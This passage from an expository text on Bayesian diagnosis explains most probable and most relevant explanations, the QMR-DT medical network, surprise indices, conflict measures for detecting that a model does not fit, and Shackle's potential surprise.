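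Many diagnostic networks have loops, however. Two diseases that share two symptoms are connected by two routes, and simple message passing no longer gives reliable answers. Pearl described two main remedies. One is to merge variables until the loops disappear, but merging ten yes-or-no variables produces one variable with 1,024 values. The other is to assume values for a few variables that cut all the loops, pass messages as usual, and repeat this for every combination of those values. With *c* yes-or-no variables to fix, that takes 2ᶜ runs, which is 32 for five variables and about a billion for thirty.

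Pearl demonstrated the second remedy on a problem adapted from Peng and Reggia, with four diseases and four symptoms. The patient has only the first and third symptoms. Fixing whether the patient has the first disease cuts all the loops, so two runs are enough. If the patient has the first disease, the best explanation is that disease alone, with a score of 0.00083. If not, the best explanation is the second and third diseases together, with a score of 0.0072. The pair is the better explanation by a factor of nearly 9, largely because the first disease has a prior probability of only 1%.

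If that prior rose above about 8%, the best explanation would switch abruptly from the pair to the first disease alone, and it would switch back if the prior fell below the same threshold. In the car horn example, by contrast, ECHO kept a hypothesis it had already accepted despite evidence that would otherwise have led to its rejection. The most probable explanation depends only on the network and the evidence, so the order in which the evidence arrives does not matter.

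Pearl noted that people are more like ECHO in this respect. Someone who sees a drawing of a cube one way has trouble seeing it the other way, and beliefs often outlast the evidence for them. He suggested that people forget the evidence and keep the conclusion, or that they reason about networks with loops as if they had none.

### How added detail changes the winner

Pearl gives the example of a patient whose medical test shows an 80% chance that he is healthy. The most probable explanation is that he is healthy. The patient then thinks of ten equally likely plans for what he will do with his good health, such as a trip to the Bahamas. If the network includes these plans, each combination of "healthy" and one plan has a probability of 8%. "Ill" is not subdivided and still has a probability of 20%, so the most probable explanation is now that he is ill, even though his chance of being healthy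 is still 80%.

The plans are not evidence about the patient's health, and belief updating would still give him an 80% chance of being healthy. Belief revision goes wrong because it has to assign a value to every variable, including the irrelevant ones.

Pearl's first remedy was to include only the causes of the evidence, which excludes holiday plans. He thought this was not enough, because with some imagination almost anything can count as a cause. So someone also has to choose the variables that matter for the decision. The program adds up the probabilities over all the other variables and then finds the most probable combination of the chosen ones. Yuan, Lim and Lu (2011), in *Most Relevant Explanation in Bayesian Networks*, call the result the maximum a posteriori assignment, or MAP. Here, adding up the probabilities of the ten plans restores the 80% probability that the patient is healthy,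 so the MAP for the patient's health is "healthy".

To get this answer, a program has to add the probabilities across the holiday plans before it chooses a value for the patient's health. If it finds the most probable explanation first and then deletes the holiday plans, it is left with the wrong value for the patient's health.

MAP still depends on how finely one divides the chosen variables. Yuan and colleagues use an example from Solomon Shimony. Mr Smith has an 80% chance of being healthy. If he is healthy, he goes hiking 90% of the time and has a 99% chance of surviving his holiday wherever he spends it. If he is unwell, he stays at home 80% of the time and has a 90% chance of surviving there. He survives, and the program has to explain this in terms of his health and where he went.

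"Healthy and hiking" scores 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.99, or 0.71, and "unwell and at home" scores 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.14. But if the network lists 100 equally likely trails instead of "hiking", each trail scores only 0.007. "Unwell and at home" then has the highest score, although nothing about Mr Smith has changed.

Pearl concluded that the most probable explanation is justified only for "small worlds, precompiled by a fairly astute decision maker". Like ECHO's results, the explanation depends on choices people make before the program runs. Pearl included this work in his book *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, which has a section called "Is a Most-Probable Explanation Adequate?"

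### QMR-DT

Shwe, Middleton and colleagues (1991), in *Probabilistic Diagnosis Using a Reformulation of the INTERNIST-1/QMR Knowledge Base*, turned INTERNIST-1's knowledge base into a Bayesian network called QMR-DT, which let them try the approach on a very large medical problem. QMR was the successor to INTERNIST-1, and DT stands for "decision-theoretic", because they planned to add the costs and benefits of tests and treatments later.

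The network has two layers, with 534 diseases above and 4,040 findings below. Its 40,740 arrows run from each disease to the findings in its profile. A patient may have any number of diseases. A complete table for a finding with 20 possible causes would need over a million probabilities, so the team used a version of Peng and Reggia's formula called the leaky noisy-OR:

> P(finding | diseases) = 1 − (1 − leak) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

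Each *p* is the probability that the finding occurs if the patient has only that disease and there is no leak. The leak, which Peng and Reggia's formula lacked, is the probability that the finding occurs for some other reason, such as a laboratory error or a disease not on the list. With the leak included, a single unexplained finding no longer rules out a hypothesis.

Most of the numbers came from INTERNIST-1. One of its developers, Randolph Miller, translated the five frequency levels into probability ranges with midpoints of 2.5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 98.5%. The team dropped the evoking strengths, since a program can use Bayes' theorem to infer the causes of a finding.

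Import, the measure of how important it was to explain a finding, became the basis of the leak. A physician on the team took 44 findings and estimated how often each was due to a significant disease when it occurred. A straight line fitted to these estimates rose from 39% for an import of 1 to 92% for an import of 5. If *s* is this share, the leak is:

> leak = P(a listed disease causes the finding) × (1 − s) / s

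Suppose the listed diseases cause a finding in 1% of patients. The leak is then about 1.6% if the finding has an import of 1, and about 0.09% if it has an import of 5. The finding favours a disease that causes it half the time over one that never causes it by about 32 to 1 with the lower import and about 575 to 1 with the higher. INTERNIST-1's penalty for unexplained findings had a similar effect, but the leak has a definite meaning that doctors could check against data. The estimates behind it were rough, though, and import accounted for only 41% of their variation.

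INTERNIST-1 had no separate prior probabilities, so the team took them from records of about 192,000 patients discharged from American hospitals in 1984. The priors ranged from 2% for common conditions such as asthma and diabetes to 0.002% for a rare hormone disorder.

Shwe and colleagues list the network's main assumptions and say where each one fails:

- Diseases occur independently. In fact, a narrowed aortic valve makes heart failure much more likely.
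- Findings are independent once the diseases are known. But an overactive parathyroid gland can cause both muscle weakness and constipation by raising the calcium in the blood, so a patient with one of them is more likely to have the other.
- Diseases and findings are either present or absent, although cirrhosis of the liver, for example, can be mild or severe.
- Different diseases cause a finding by separate mechanisms. Bone marrow cancer can also raise calcium, so it can cause muscle weakness in the same way as the parathyroid disease.
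- Diseases cause findings. The network therefore treats a history of smoking as an effect of a heart attack.

The last of these repeats INTERNIST-1's mistake of mixing the causes of a disease with its effects. The team planned to correct the assumptions that turned out to matter most.

### Calculating and testing the probabilities

QMR-DT does belief updating, so it outputs a probability for each disease. An exact brute-force calculation would go through 2⁵³⁴ combinations of diseases. Shwe and colleagues estimated that this would take more than 10¹⁴⁴ years on a machine doing 100 billion multiplications a second. A faster exact method by Heckerman took about a minute for nine positive findings, but its running time grew exponentially with the number of positive findings.

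They therefore estimated the probabilities by random sampling:

1. The program draws a random combination of diseases.
2. It calculates how probable the patient's findings are given that combination, and uses this as the combination's weight.
3. After 40,000 draws, it estimates the probability of each disease as the share of the total weight that belongs to combinations containing it.

Most random combinations of diseases would explain almost none of the findings, so the program concentrates on promising diseases and adjusts the weights to compensate. It starts with about 20 diseases chosen by a quick method that, like INTERNIST-1, selects diseases and removes the findings they explain. It later concentrates on the diseases that are scoring well.

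In a companion paper with the same title, Middleton, Shwe and colleagues compared QMR-DT with QMR on cases written to teach doctors. They started with 62 cases, removed those that the programs could not represent and those with more than one disease, and used 15 of the rest during development, which left 23.

The two programs ranked the correct diseases about equally well, with no statistically significant difference. But 23 cases are too few to rule out a real difference, and cases with one disease don't test the network's main advantage. A simpler version that assumed every patient had exactly one disease did slightly better than the full program, though again not significantly. The test may also have underestimated QMR, since doctors normally used it interactively.

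Middleton and colleagues then changed parts of the network. Giving every disease the same prior probability made little difference, but using the same leak for every finding made the rankings significantly worse, and in four cases the correct disease fell out of the top 20. So in these cases, knowing how often a finding occurs without a listed disease mattered more than knowing how common each disease is. But they set the uniform leak at 1 in 100,000, whereas the median in the original network was about 19 in 100,000, and another value might have done less harm.

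One case revealed a problem with the priors. The hospital statistics listed 3,000 patients with a hormone disorder called primary aldosteronism, all of them women, so the program set the prior probability of the disorder in men to zero. The patient in this case was a man with the disorder, and under Bayes' theorem no finding can raise a probability of zero. The team corrected the prior and ran the case again.

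QMR-DT took an average of 94 minutes per case on a personal computer of the time, while QMR took 5 to 20 seconds. On harder cases with many findings and several diseases, two runs of the sampling program often gave noticeably different probabilities, though a later version was more consistent.

### Most relevant explanation

Belief updating considers diseases one at a time, and MAP gives a value for every chosen variable. With QMR-DT's diseases as the chosen variables, a MAP would name a few diseases and then list over 500 that the patient does not have. Yuan and colleagues wanted explanations that include only the variables that help to explain the evidence. Their method, most relevant explanation, considers every partial assignment, such as "bronchitis" or "bronchitis and no tuberculosis". It chooses the one with the highest generalized Bayes factor:

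> GBF = P(evidence | explanation) / P(evidence | the explanation is false)

The Bayes factor of an explanation equals its posterior odds divided by its prior odds. For a single yes-or-no hypothesis, it is the likelihood ratio that Heckerman used to reinterpret MYCIN's certainty factors.

Suppose the evidence raises the probability of a disease from 10% to 50%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1, so the score, which is the new odds divided by the old, is 9. If the explanation also includes an irrelevant detail, such as a coin landing heads, its probability rises from 5% to 25%, and the score falls to about 6.3. The extra detail does not change the likelihood of the evidence, so a method that ranks explanations by likelihood alone would rank the two equally.

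Yuan and colleagues proved that this happens whenever an added variable is independent of the evidence, given an explanation that the evidence supports. They also derived how relevant a new detail must be to earn a place. With the first part of the explanation taken as given, the detail must make the evidence more probable by a factor greater than:

> P(explanation is false) / P(explanation is false | evidence)

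For the disease in this example, the threshold is 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. The threshold rises as the existing explanation becomes more certain, which makes additions harder to justify.

The main example for most relevant explanation is an electric circuit with four gates that should block the current. Current gets through if gate A is defective, or if B and at least one of C and D are defective. Given that current is flowing, the most probable state of all four gates (the MAP assignment) is that B and C are defective and A and D are working. Most relevant explanation leaves out the two working gates and selects "B and C are defective", with a score of 42.6, ahead of "A is defective", with 39.4. Once B and C are known to be defective, adding "A is defective" scores only 1.03, so the method captures explaining away.

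They tried the method on small networks from earlier research and compared it with MAP and three other methods. The table gives some of the results.

| Observation | Best MAP assignment | Most relevant explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current flows through the circuit | B and C defective, A and D fine | B and C defective | 42.6 |
| A student fails a course | Bad at theory, good at practice, no extra work, other factors favourable | Bad at theory | 3.0 |
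| A patient is short of breath | Bronchitis, no lung cancer, no tuberculosis | Bronchitis | 6.1 |
| A patient has an abnormal X-ray | Lung cancer and bronchitis, no tuberculosis | Lung cancer | 16.4 |

The X-ray example shows the benefit best. Bronchitis does not affect the X-ray in this network, but it is common among smokers, who are also more likely to have lung cancer. The MAP explanation includes bronchitis because it is probable, but the new method leaves it out.

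Two of the other methods built explanations one variable at a time. In the circuit, both started with gate A, because it has the largest effect by itself, and neither found the combination of B and C. The third method simplified the best MAP assignments by deleting variables. Yuan and colleagues report that it explained the abnormal X-ray by the *absence* of lung cancer, with a likelihood of 0.98. But 0.98 is the network's figure for patients who have lung cancer, and their scores imply only about 0.06 for patients who don't. The label was probably reversed, in which case the third method also found the right answer.

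They also returned to Mr Smith and supposed that he had died on holiday. With a single "hiking" option, MAP and most relevant explanation both gave "unwell and hiking". With 100 separate trails, the MAP changed to "unwell and at home", although an unwell Mr Smith is much safer at home. Most relevant explanation changed only to "unwell". It is therefore still sensitive to added detail, but less so than MAP.

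These examples are encouraging, but the networks are tiny, and only Yuan and colleagues judged which explanations were "intuitive". The score also has the weakness that Adams found in certainty factors. It measures how much the evidence changes the odds of an explanation, not how probable the explanation is afterward.

Suppose a common disease affects 1 person in 10 and causes a certain symptom half the time. A rare disease affects 1 person in 10,000 and always causes the symptom. Of people with neither disease, 5% have the symptom. The score is about 10.0 for the common disease and 10.5 for the rare one, so the rare disease is the most relevant explanation. But a patient with the symptom has a 53% chance of having the common disease and a 0.1% chance of having the rare one.

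## Detecting that no hypothesis in the model fits

A Bayesian network calculates the probability of each diagnosis on the assumption that the network is right. If a patient has a disease the network leaves out, the program still produces probabilities, and one of them may be high. *Analysis in HUGIN of Data Conflict* (Jensen, Chamberlain and colleagues, 1990) gives the example of a system that monitors pregnancies through blood tests and covers only the diseases that matter in pregnant women. If a laboratory sends it a man's blood by mistake, it will analyse the sample as usual. A wrongly recorded test result can make its conclusions just as wrong.

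Any long list of findings is improbable, even when the network is right, so warning the doctor whenever the network gives the findings a very low probability would cause false alarms. Suppose a patient has 50 independent findings, each with an 80% chance of being normal. The most probable result is that all 50 are normal, and even that happens only about once in 70,000 patients. Zagorecki, Kozniewski and Druzdzel (2015), in *An Approximation of Surprise Index as a Measure of Confidence*, make the same point with a fair coin. Any particular sequence of 5 tosses has a probability of about 3%, and any particular sequence of 20 has a probability of just under one in a million. A program that gave a warning below one in a million would never warn after 5 tosses and would always warn after 20, even though its model of the coin was right.

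### Weaver's bridge hand

In 1948 the mathematician Warren Weaver discussed this problem using bridge, a card game in which each player gets 13 of the 52 cards. The chance of any particular hand is 1 in 635,013,559,600, but a player who picks up an ordinary mixed hand has no reason to suspect the dealer of cheating.

Weaver proposed comparing the probability of what happened with the probabilities of everything that could have happened. Cook (2024), in *A surprising result about surprise index*, gives the formula:

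> surprise index = ( p₁² + p₂² + … ) / (probability of the actual outcome)

The numerator is the average probability of an outcome, weighted by how often each outcome occurs. All bridge hands are equally probable, so every hand has an index of 1. Cook's contrasting example is the number of legs a randomly chosen person has. The index is about 1 for two legs and very large for any other number.

The sum in the numerator can be hard to work out. Weaver spent hours trying to calculate it for the Poisson distribution, which describes how many independent events occur in a fixed period, and gave up on it as "a dreadfully sticky mess". R. M. Redheffer worked it out in 1951. When the average count λ is large, the sum is close to 1 / (2√(πλ)). For a laboratory that averages 100 positive tests a day, the sum is about 0.028. A day with exactly 100 positives has a probability of only 4%, but its index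 is 0.7, so it is not surprising. A day with 130 positives has an index of about 50.

The statistician I. J. Good extended the index to a family of measures, and in 1956 he worked it out for sets of measurements that follow a joint normal distribution (the bell curve in several dimensions). One of his versions takes log(1/p) for the actual outcome, where p is the outcome's probability, and subtracts the average of log(1/p) over all outcomes. If a test is abnormal in 1% of patients, an abnormal result has a Weaver index of 98 and scores 6.6 on this version with base-2 logarithms.

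A hand of thirteen spades also has a Weaver index of 1, yet it would astonish most players. According to Science News' *Thirteen Spades*, ten million players dealing twenty hands a day would need more than eight years to produce one, and mathematicians scoff at how often newspapers report such hands.

Part of the explanation is how people group the outcomes. If the only two outcomes are "all one suit" and "anything else", the index for "all one suit" is about 160 billion. So Weaver's index depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities, as did Pearl's most probable explanation in the example of the patient who added his holiday plans.

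Thirteen spades also suggest a rival hypothesis. A cheat or a practical joker might arrange that hand but would hardly bother to arrange an ordinary one. If someone stacks the cards in one deal in a million, and a quarter of those deals give the player thirteen spades, the odds are about 160,000 to 1 that a hand of thirteen spades came from a stacked deal.

In *What Makes Something Surprising?*, Baras and Na'aman cite a similar idea from the philosopher Paul Horwich, that surprising events cast doubt on what we believe about the circumstances. They reject it as a general account and argue that a fact is surprising if it is both unexpected and significant to the person. They may be right about the emotion, but Horwich's idea is closer to what a diagnostic program needs, because the program's user wants to know whether to doubt the network.

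### Testing a model without a rival

Statisticians commonly test a model by itself with a significance test, which computes the probability that the model, if it were right, would produce a result at least as extreme as the actual one. This probability is called the p-value, and by convention a value below 5% counts against the model. If a coin lands heads 16 times in 20 tosses, a fair coin would be as likely to produce that exact sequence as any other, but it would give at least 16 heads or at least 16 tails only 1.2% of the time.

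*Surprise!* (Cole, Edwards and Greenland, 2020) recommends converting p-values to bits of surprise and criticizes fixed cutoffs. A p-value of p converts to −log₂ p bits, so the usual 5% cutoff is 4.3 bits, only slightly more surprising than four heads in a row.

A significance test needs someone to decide what counts as extreme. Counting heads makes sense if one suspects a biased coin, but a sequence that alternates perfectly between heads and tails would pass that test. Howard (2009), in *Significance testing with no alternative hypothesis*, proposes a modified p-value for cases where nobody has an alternative in mind. The method rejects a model if the result is surprising compared with what else might have happened, and Howard relates it to Weaver's and Good's surprise indices.

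On the opposing view, evidence can only support one hypothesis over another. Sixteen heads count against a fair coin only because a biased coin would make them more probable. People who hold this view usually also accept the likelihood principle, which says that only the probability of the actual observations matters. A p-value violates the principle because it includes the probability of more extreme results that nobody observed.

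Bayes' theorem supports the comparative view. The observed data change the odds between two models only through the probability each model gives to those data, so results that nobody observed do not affect the odds.

To calculate the odds that a network is wrong, its builder needs the probability of the findings if it is wrong, and the hypothesis "none of the above" makes no definite predictions. Laskey (2013), in *Conflict and Surprise*, first published in 1991, points out that an exact answer would require building the better model first. But a warning is meant to tell people when a better model is worth building.

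### Habbema's surprising observations

In 1976, writing about medical diagnosis, J. D. F. Habbema proposed a measure that doesn't require an alternative for comparison. It adds up the probabilities of all the combinations of findings that are no more probable than the one observed. If the total is below a threshold, the case needs extra attention. Habbema thought a threshold between 1% and 10% was realistic.

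Suppose a network includes a blood test and a urine test. Each is abnormal in 10% of patients, but mostly because of different diseases that rarely occur together, so both are abnormal in only 1 patient in 1,000.

| Abnormal tests | Probability in the network | Probability if the tests were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Blood test only | 0.099 | 0.09 |
| Urine test only | 0.099 | 0.09 |
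| Neither | 0.801 | 0.81 |

Two abnormal tests are the least probable combination, so Habbema's index for a patient with both is 0.1%, far below the threshold. For a patient with only an abnormal blood test, the index is 0.1% + 9.9% + 9.9%, or 19.9%, which is unremarkable.

The index depends on how it treats equally probable combinations. Zagorecki and colleagues include only combinations less probable than the observed one, and note that every sequence of fair coin tosses then scores 0. Since low scores mean surprise, every sequence would be as surprising as possible. The version Jensen and colleagues describe also includes equally probable combinations, so every sequence scores 100%, which agrees with Weaver.

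A bigger obstacle is the amount of computation. Fifty yes-or-no findings have about a quadrillion combinations. Zagorecki and colleagues propose an approximation that avoids listing them:

1. Draw random cases from the network and calculate the logarithm of each one's probability.
2. Find the average and standard deviation of these logarithms.
3. Treat the logarithms as normally distributed, and read off how often a case would be less probable than the actual one.

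For example, if the patient's figure is two standard deviations below the average, the index is about 2.3%. The approximation relies on having many variables, and the short paper reports no results from real networks.

Ratheesh, Dagan and colleagues (2023) show in *Using Surprise Index for Competency Assessment in Autonomous Decision-Making* that the index has an exact formula when the measurements follow a joint normal distribution. It depends only on how far the measurements are from their expected values, after allowing for their spread and correlations. One measurement two standard deviations from its average has an index of 4.6%. A hundred independent measurements, each off by one standard deviation, have an index of about 48%, because that much scatter is expected. They used the formula to check whether a spacecraft controlled by a machine-learning system was following its required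 orbit.

### The conflict measure in HUGIN

Jensen and colleagues wanted a measure that a program could calculate for large networks. They worked at Aalborg University in Denmark on HUGIN, a program for reasoning with Bayesian networks. To illustrate the problem, they continued the story of Mr Holmes, who has now installed a seismometer at home that he can read from his office. A burglar walking around would nearly always cause large vibrations, and an earthquake would nearly always cause at least small ones. Dr Watson calls to say that the alarm is ringing, but the seismometer shows no vibration.

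The network still calculates probabilities for a burglary and an earthquake, but these don't show that the findings fit together badly. Habbema's index for the pair of findings is 3%.

Jensen and colleagues reasoned that findings with a common cause should occur together more often than they would by chance. Their conflict measure compares the two probabilities:

> conf = log₂ ( P(x) × P(y) × … / P(x, y, …) )

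The numerator is the probability the findings would have if they were independent, and the denominator is their joint probability in the network. A positive value may indicate conflict. Holmes's findings score 4.5 bits, so they occur together about 23 times less often than they would if they were independent. The two abnormal tests score log₂(0.01 / 0.001) = log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

HUGIN gets these probabilities almost free, as a by-product of its usual calculations. The measure also breaks down into parts. The conflict in a large set of findings equals the conflict within each of two groups plus the conflict between the groups, so a program can trace where a high value comes from. (A conflict set in a circuit, by contrast, is a list of components that cannot all be working.)

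They tested the measure on part of MUNIN, a large network for diagnosing muscle and nerve disorders. Steen Andreassen, who had built the network, gave them a set of findings for a healthy thumb muscle. The conflict was 23.3, meaning the findings were about ten million times less probable than if they had been independent. The program traced most of the conflict to one part of the network, and Andreassen recognized that he had given 200 microvolts for a measurement that should have been 540. With the correct value, the conflict fell to −1.5. The demonstration is convincing because the error was unintentional.

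MUNIN's builders had previously tried adding "other" states for unknown causes. These resemble Sherlock's "unknown" mode for circuit components, but a network needs a probability for every finding given "other", and nobody knows what "other" stands for. The builders therefore had to enter conflicting findings and adjust the probabilities until "other" became probable at the right times. The extra states could also make the calculations much larger.

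### Laskey's bound

Jensen and colleagues gave only an intuitive argument for their measure, and they did not know how large a value had to be to matter. Kathryn Laskey, of George Mason University, supplied a theorem. She treated independence as one example of a "straw model", a simple rival that nobody takes seriously but that may fit better than the network when the network fails. Her index is:

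> c = log₂ ( P(findings | straw model) / P(findings | network) )

This is the weight of evidence for the straw model against the network. She proved that if the network is right, and someone chose the straw model before seeing the findings, the chance that *c* exceeds K is at most 2⁻ᴷ. The proof is short:

1. Take every combination of findings that the straw model makes more than 2ᴷ times as probable as the network does.
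2. The network's probability for each of these is less than the straw model's probability divided by 2ᴷ.
3. Adding them up, the network's total for all these combinations is less than the straw model's total divided by 2ᴷ.
4. The straw model's total cannot be more than 1, so the network's total is less than 2⁻ᴷ.

If MUNIN's network was right, for example, the chance of a conflict of 23.3 was at most one in ten million. The true chance can be far below the limit. The two abnormal tests produce a conflict that, by the theorem, occurs in at most 10% of patients, but the actual figure is 0.1%.

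The straw model must be chosen before the evidence is known, because anyone can invent a perfect rival afterwards. For example, the hypothesis that someone stacked the cards to produce exactly this bridge hand makes the hand 635 billion times more probable than a fair deal does, a difference of 39 bits. Laskey calls this a "20-20 hindsight" model. Similarly, if a program checks 100 straw models and reports the best, the limit becomes 100 times as high.

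The theorem uses the probabilities of findings that could have occurred but did not, which seems to violate the likelihood principle. Laskey replies that the principle applies to a person's true model, whereas a network is a simplification that its builders adopted to save work. Findings that did not occur can be relevant to whether that simplification is still acceptable. The reply is reasonable, since a network leaves out much of what its builders believe. Only the threshold for the index needs this defence, because it depends on findings that did not occur, while the index itself compares two models on the actual findings alone.

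### Why zero is a poor threshold

Jensen and colleagues expected findings from an ordinary case to give a negative value. Laskey gave an example where the value is positive 55% of the time even though the network is right. The network has two variables with three possible values each. Five of the nine combinations each have a probability of 11%, just under what it would be if the variables were independent, so all five count as conflicts.

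In the blood and urine example, even a patient whose tests are both normal has a positive conflict of log₂(0.81 / 0.801), or 0.016, and 80% of patients have two normal results. A program that warned at every positive value would warn about nearly every healthy patient.

These values are tiny, however, never exceeding 0.03 bits in Laskey's example. Her theorem shows why such small values mean nothing, because the limit is 100% when K = 0. She also showed that the average conflict is never positive if the network is right, and is zero only if the findings are independent. For the two tests, the average is about −0.01.

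### From surprise to the probability of failure

A conflict of 3.3 bits does not say how likely the network is to be wrong. That depends on how often cases fall outside it. If ε is the prior probability that the network does not apply, Bayes' theorem gives:

> odds that the network fails = ( ε / (1 − ε) ) × ( P(findings | network fails) / P(findings | network applies) )

Suppose ε, the prior probability that the network does not apply, is 0.01, and the straw model, in which the findings are independent, describes what happens when it does not. The two abnormal tests are ten times as probable under the straw model as under the network, so the odds that the network does not apply are (0.01 / 0.99) × 10, or about 0.101. That is a probability of only about 9%, because the prior odds favored the network by 99 to 1. The conflict would have to reach 6.6 bits before failure became more probable than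 not.

The probability of failure also depends on the straw model. Independence is a convenient guess that can badly understate this probability. If the patients outside the network mostly had an unlisted disease that made both tests abnormal half the time, the likelihood ratio would be 500 and the probability of failure would be 83%.

### A rare disease or a case outside the network

A rare case can produce a conflict even when the network is correct and covers that case. Jensen and colleagues added a flood to Holmes's network, with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000. A flood would set off the alarm without shaking the house, but the conflict stayed at 4.5 because floods are rare.

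They therefore proposed a further check. A hypothesis H can explain the conflict away if:

> log₂ ( P(H | findings) / P(H) ) > conf

For the flood, the left side is 5.6, so the hypothesis passes the check. But its probability has risen only to about 5%, so the check shows that a flood is worth investigating, not that one has occurred. When Holmes looks out of the window and sees heavy rain, the probability of a flood rises to 84%.

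Laskey also recommends looking for a finding that is probable if the rare hypothesis is true and improbable otherwise. Suppose the network with the two tests includes a disease that affects 8 people in 10,000 and always makes both tests abnormal. The disease then accounts for 0.0008 of the 0.001 probability that both tests are abnormal. It also causes a rash in 90% of patients, while 1% of other people have the rash. For cases outside the network, the straw model gives the rash its overall frequency, which is also about 1%.

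| | Two abnormal tests | Rash also present | Rash absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare disease in the network | 72.7% | 99.6% | 21.2% |
| Another cause in the network | 18.2% | 0.3% | 52.4% |
| Case outside the network | 9.2% | 0.1% | 26.4% |
| Conflict in bits | 3.3 | −2.8 | 5.2 |

If the rash is present, the three findings fit together and the conflict disappears. If it is absent, the network no longer has its best explanation, and the probability that the case lies outside the network nearly triples. A doctor who stopped after the two tests could not have known which situation applied.

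Laskey advises paying attention to improbable cases even when the network covers them, because its builders may have taken less care over diseases they expected to see rarely.

She also suggested straw models that each test one part of a network by breaking the link between a variable and its causes. Suppose Holmes can see on a camera that there is a burglar in the house and knows there has been no earthquake. The network then gives a seismometer reading of zero a probability of 1%. If a broken seismometer shows each of its three readings equally often, a reading of zero gives a likelihood ratio of 33 in favour of a fault. If the prior probability of a fault is 1%, the posterior is about 25%. Checking every variable this way takes about as much computation as adding all the possible faults to the network.

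### Straw models built by abstraction

A straw model that assumes independence is simple, but it ignores everything the network's builders knew. In their 1995 paper *On the Detection of Conflicts in Diagnostic Bayesian Networks Using Abstraction*, Kim and Valtorta (2013) describe a program they wrote to build a more realistic straw model. A person marks which variables are diagnoses and which are findings, and the program removes all the others, such as age and gender. It uses the original network to calculate the probability of each finding for every combination of diagnoses, and treats the diagnoses as independent of each other.

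They tried it on an invented network for breast cancer and liver cancer. Breast cancer is much more common in women, and it usually produces a lump that a doctor can feel. Liver cancer is linked to drinking, which is mostly a male habit in this network, and it usually comes with diabetes. A patient with both a lump and diabetes therefore fits the network badly.

| Findings | Network | Independence | Abstraction | Conflict by independence | Conflict by abstraction |
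|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lump, diabetes | 0.0452 | 0.0622 | 0.0619 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Lump, diabetes, abnormal X-ray | 0.0388 | 0.0227 | 0.0551 | −0.8 | 0.5 |

Both straw models detect the conflict between the lump and the diabetes. The independence model no longer detects it once an abnormal X-ray is added, because either cancer can cause an abnormal X-ray, so the X-ray agrees with each of the other findings. The abstraction still gives a positive value because it keeps the links between cancers and findings and drops only the background factors.

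The example shows that the choice of straw model can change the sign, but a conflict of 0.5 bits is very weak evidence. By Laskey's theorem, a correct network could produce a value that high in up to 70% of cases. (Kim and Valtorta print her limit as an equality, which would make it exactly 70%.) If the prior probability of failure were 1%, the posterior would be 1.4%. Kim and Valtorta acknowledge that the method needs testing on more realistic networks. It may also become slow, because each finding needs a probability for every combination of diagnoses, and twenty yes-or-no diagnoses have over a million combinations.

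### A test in a power station

Nielsen and Jensen (2005), in *Alert Systems for production Plants*, later gave the independence model a more demanding test when they tried to detect faults in a coal-fired power station. Faults were too rare to provide statistics, and the engineers could not say how each one would affect the sensors. So Nielsen and Jensen built a network of normal operation only, from 9,600 sets of 87 readings, and monitored the conflict measure.

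They analysed recordings of two real faults before the engineers told them what had happened. In one, the conflict became permanently positive at reading 1,136. The engineers then said that a pipe carrying coal had become clogged somewhere between readings 1,100 and 1,144. In the other, the measure indicated that the fault had started before the recording began, and the engineers confirmed that a temperature sensor had been faulty from the start.

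The total conflict can be negative even when two readings contradict each other. The sensors in a power station agree so closely that the conflict averaged about −20 in normal operation, so a contradiction that added 10 would still leave the total at −10. Nielsen and Jensen therefore recommend watching for sudden jumps as well as positive values. In a third recording, the station was burning unusually wet coal, which was not a fault. The conflict stayed below zero almost throughout, but its average rose to about −7.

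To trace a conflict, their program removes whichever reading contributes most to it, and repeats this until the conflict is low enough. For the clogged pipe, it picked out the sensor for the coal's water content. The pipe had no sensor, and a wrong water reading best explained the missing energy given the sensors the station had.

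## Potential surprise and ranking functions

The surprise index and the conflict measure both start from probabilities. The British economist G. L. S. Shackle thought that people often have no probabilities to start from when they make their most important decisions. A firm launches a product only once, and the launch itself changes the market, so the firm has no series of similar launches to count. In *Expectation in Economics* (1949), Shackle proposed measuring uncertainty by how surprised someone would be if a given outcome occurred.

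### Shackle's rules

Shackle's measure, potential surprise, is how surprising a person thinks an imagined outcome would be if it happened while the world still looked the way it does now. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, suggests a scale from 0, for an outcome that seems perfectly possible, to 10, for one that seems impossible. The person's belief in a hypothesis is the surprise they would feel if it were false.

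The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn (2017), in *Knightian Uncertainty Meets Ranking Theory*, reduces Shackle's rules to two:

- A statement that must be true carries no surprise, and a contradiction carries the maximum.
- "A or B" carries the lower of the surprises of A and B.

A hypothesis and its negation cannot both be surprising. One of them must be true, so at least one must have a surprise of 0. If both have a surprise of 0, the person has no opinion about which is true.

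Suppose a car will not start. A flat battery would not surprise the driver at all, so its degree of surprise is 0. An empty tank has degree 3 and a broken starter motor has degree 6. If these are the only possible causes, the battery can be fine only if one of the other two is the cause. The less surprising of those is the empty tank, so the driver believes to degree 3 that the battery is flat.

Probabilities for the three causes would have to add up to 100%. If the driver then thought of a faulty immobiliser, giving it any probability would mean lowering at least one of the others. Potential surprise has no fixed total, so the driver can give the immobiliser a 5 without changing the other numbers.

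Shackle grouped the possibilities that nobody has thought of into a "residual hypothesis". Someone can assign this hypothesis a surprise of 0 and still find every named hypothesis surprising. That attitude is sensible when every named explanation is bad, but Harman's rule does not allow it.

In the 1960s, the philosopher Isaac Levi took up Shackle's measure of potential surprise for a different purpose, to describe how a person's firm beliefs change. He thought that these beliefs leave some possibilities open, and that the person judges those by probability. In *Potential surprise*, Levi (1984) argued that philosophers should take Shackle's ideas seriously but that their most interesting application was not the one Shackle intended.

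Shackle never settled how surprising two things would be together. One of his rules takes the larger of the two degrees of surprise, so an empty tank and an unrelated broken starter motor would together be no more surprising than the broken starter motor alone. He considered adding the degrees but rejected the idea. Spohn suggests he may have done so because he thought people could only put degrees of surprise in order. Shackle also found no satisfactory way to define how surprising one thing would be given another, which a person needs in order to learn from evidence.

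### Revising beliefs more than once

Spohn published his theory of ranking functions in 1988 and noticed only later that he had reinvented Shackle's basic structure. He was working on a problem in belief revision theory, which describes how people should change their beliefs when they learn something that contradicts them. In the standard version, published in 1985, a person has a set of beliefs ordered by how reluctant the person is to give each one up.

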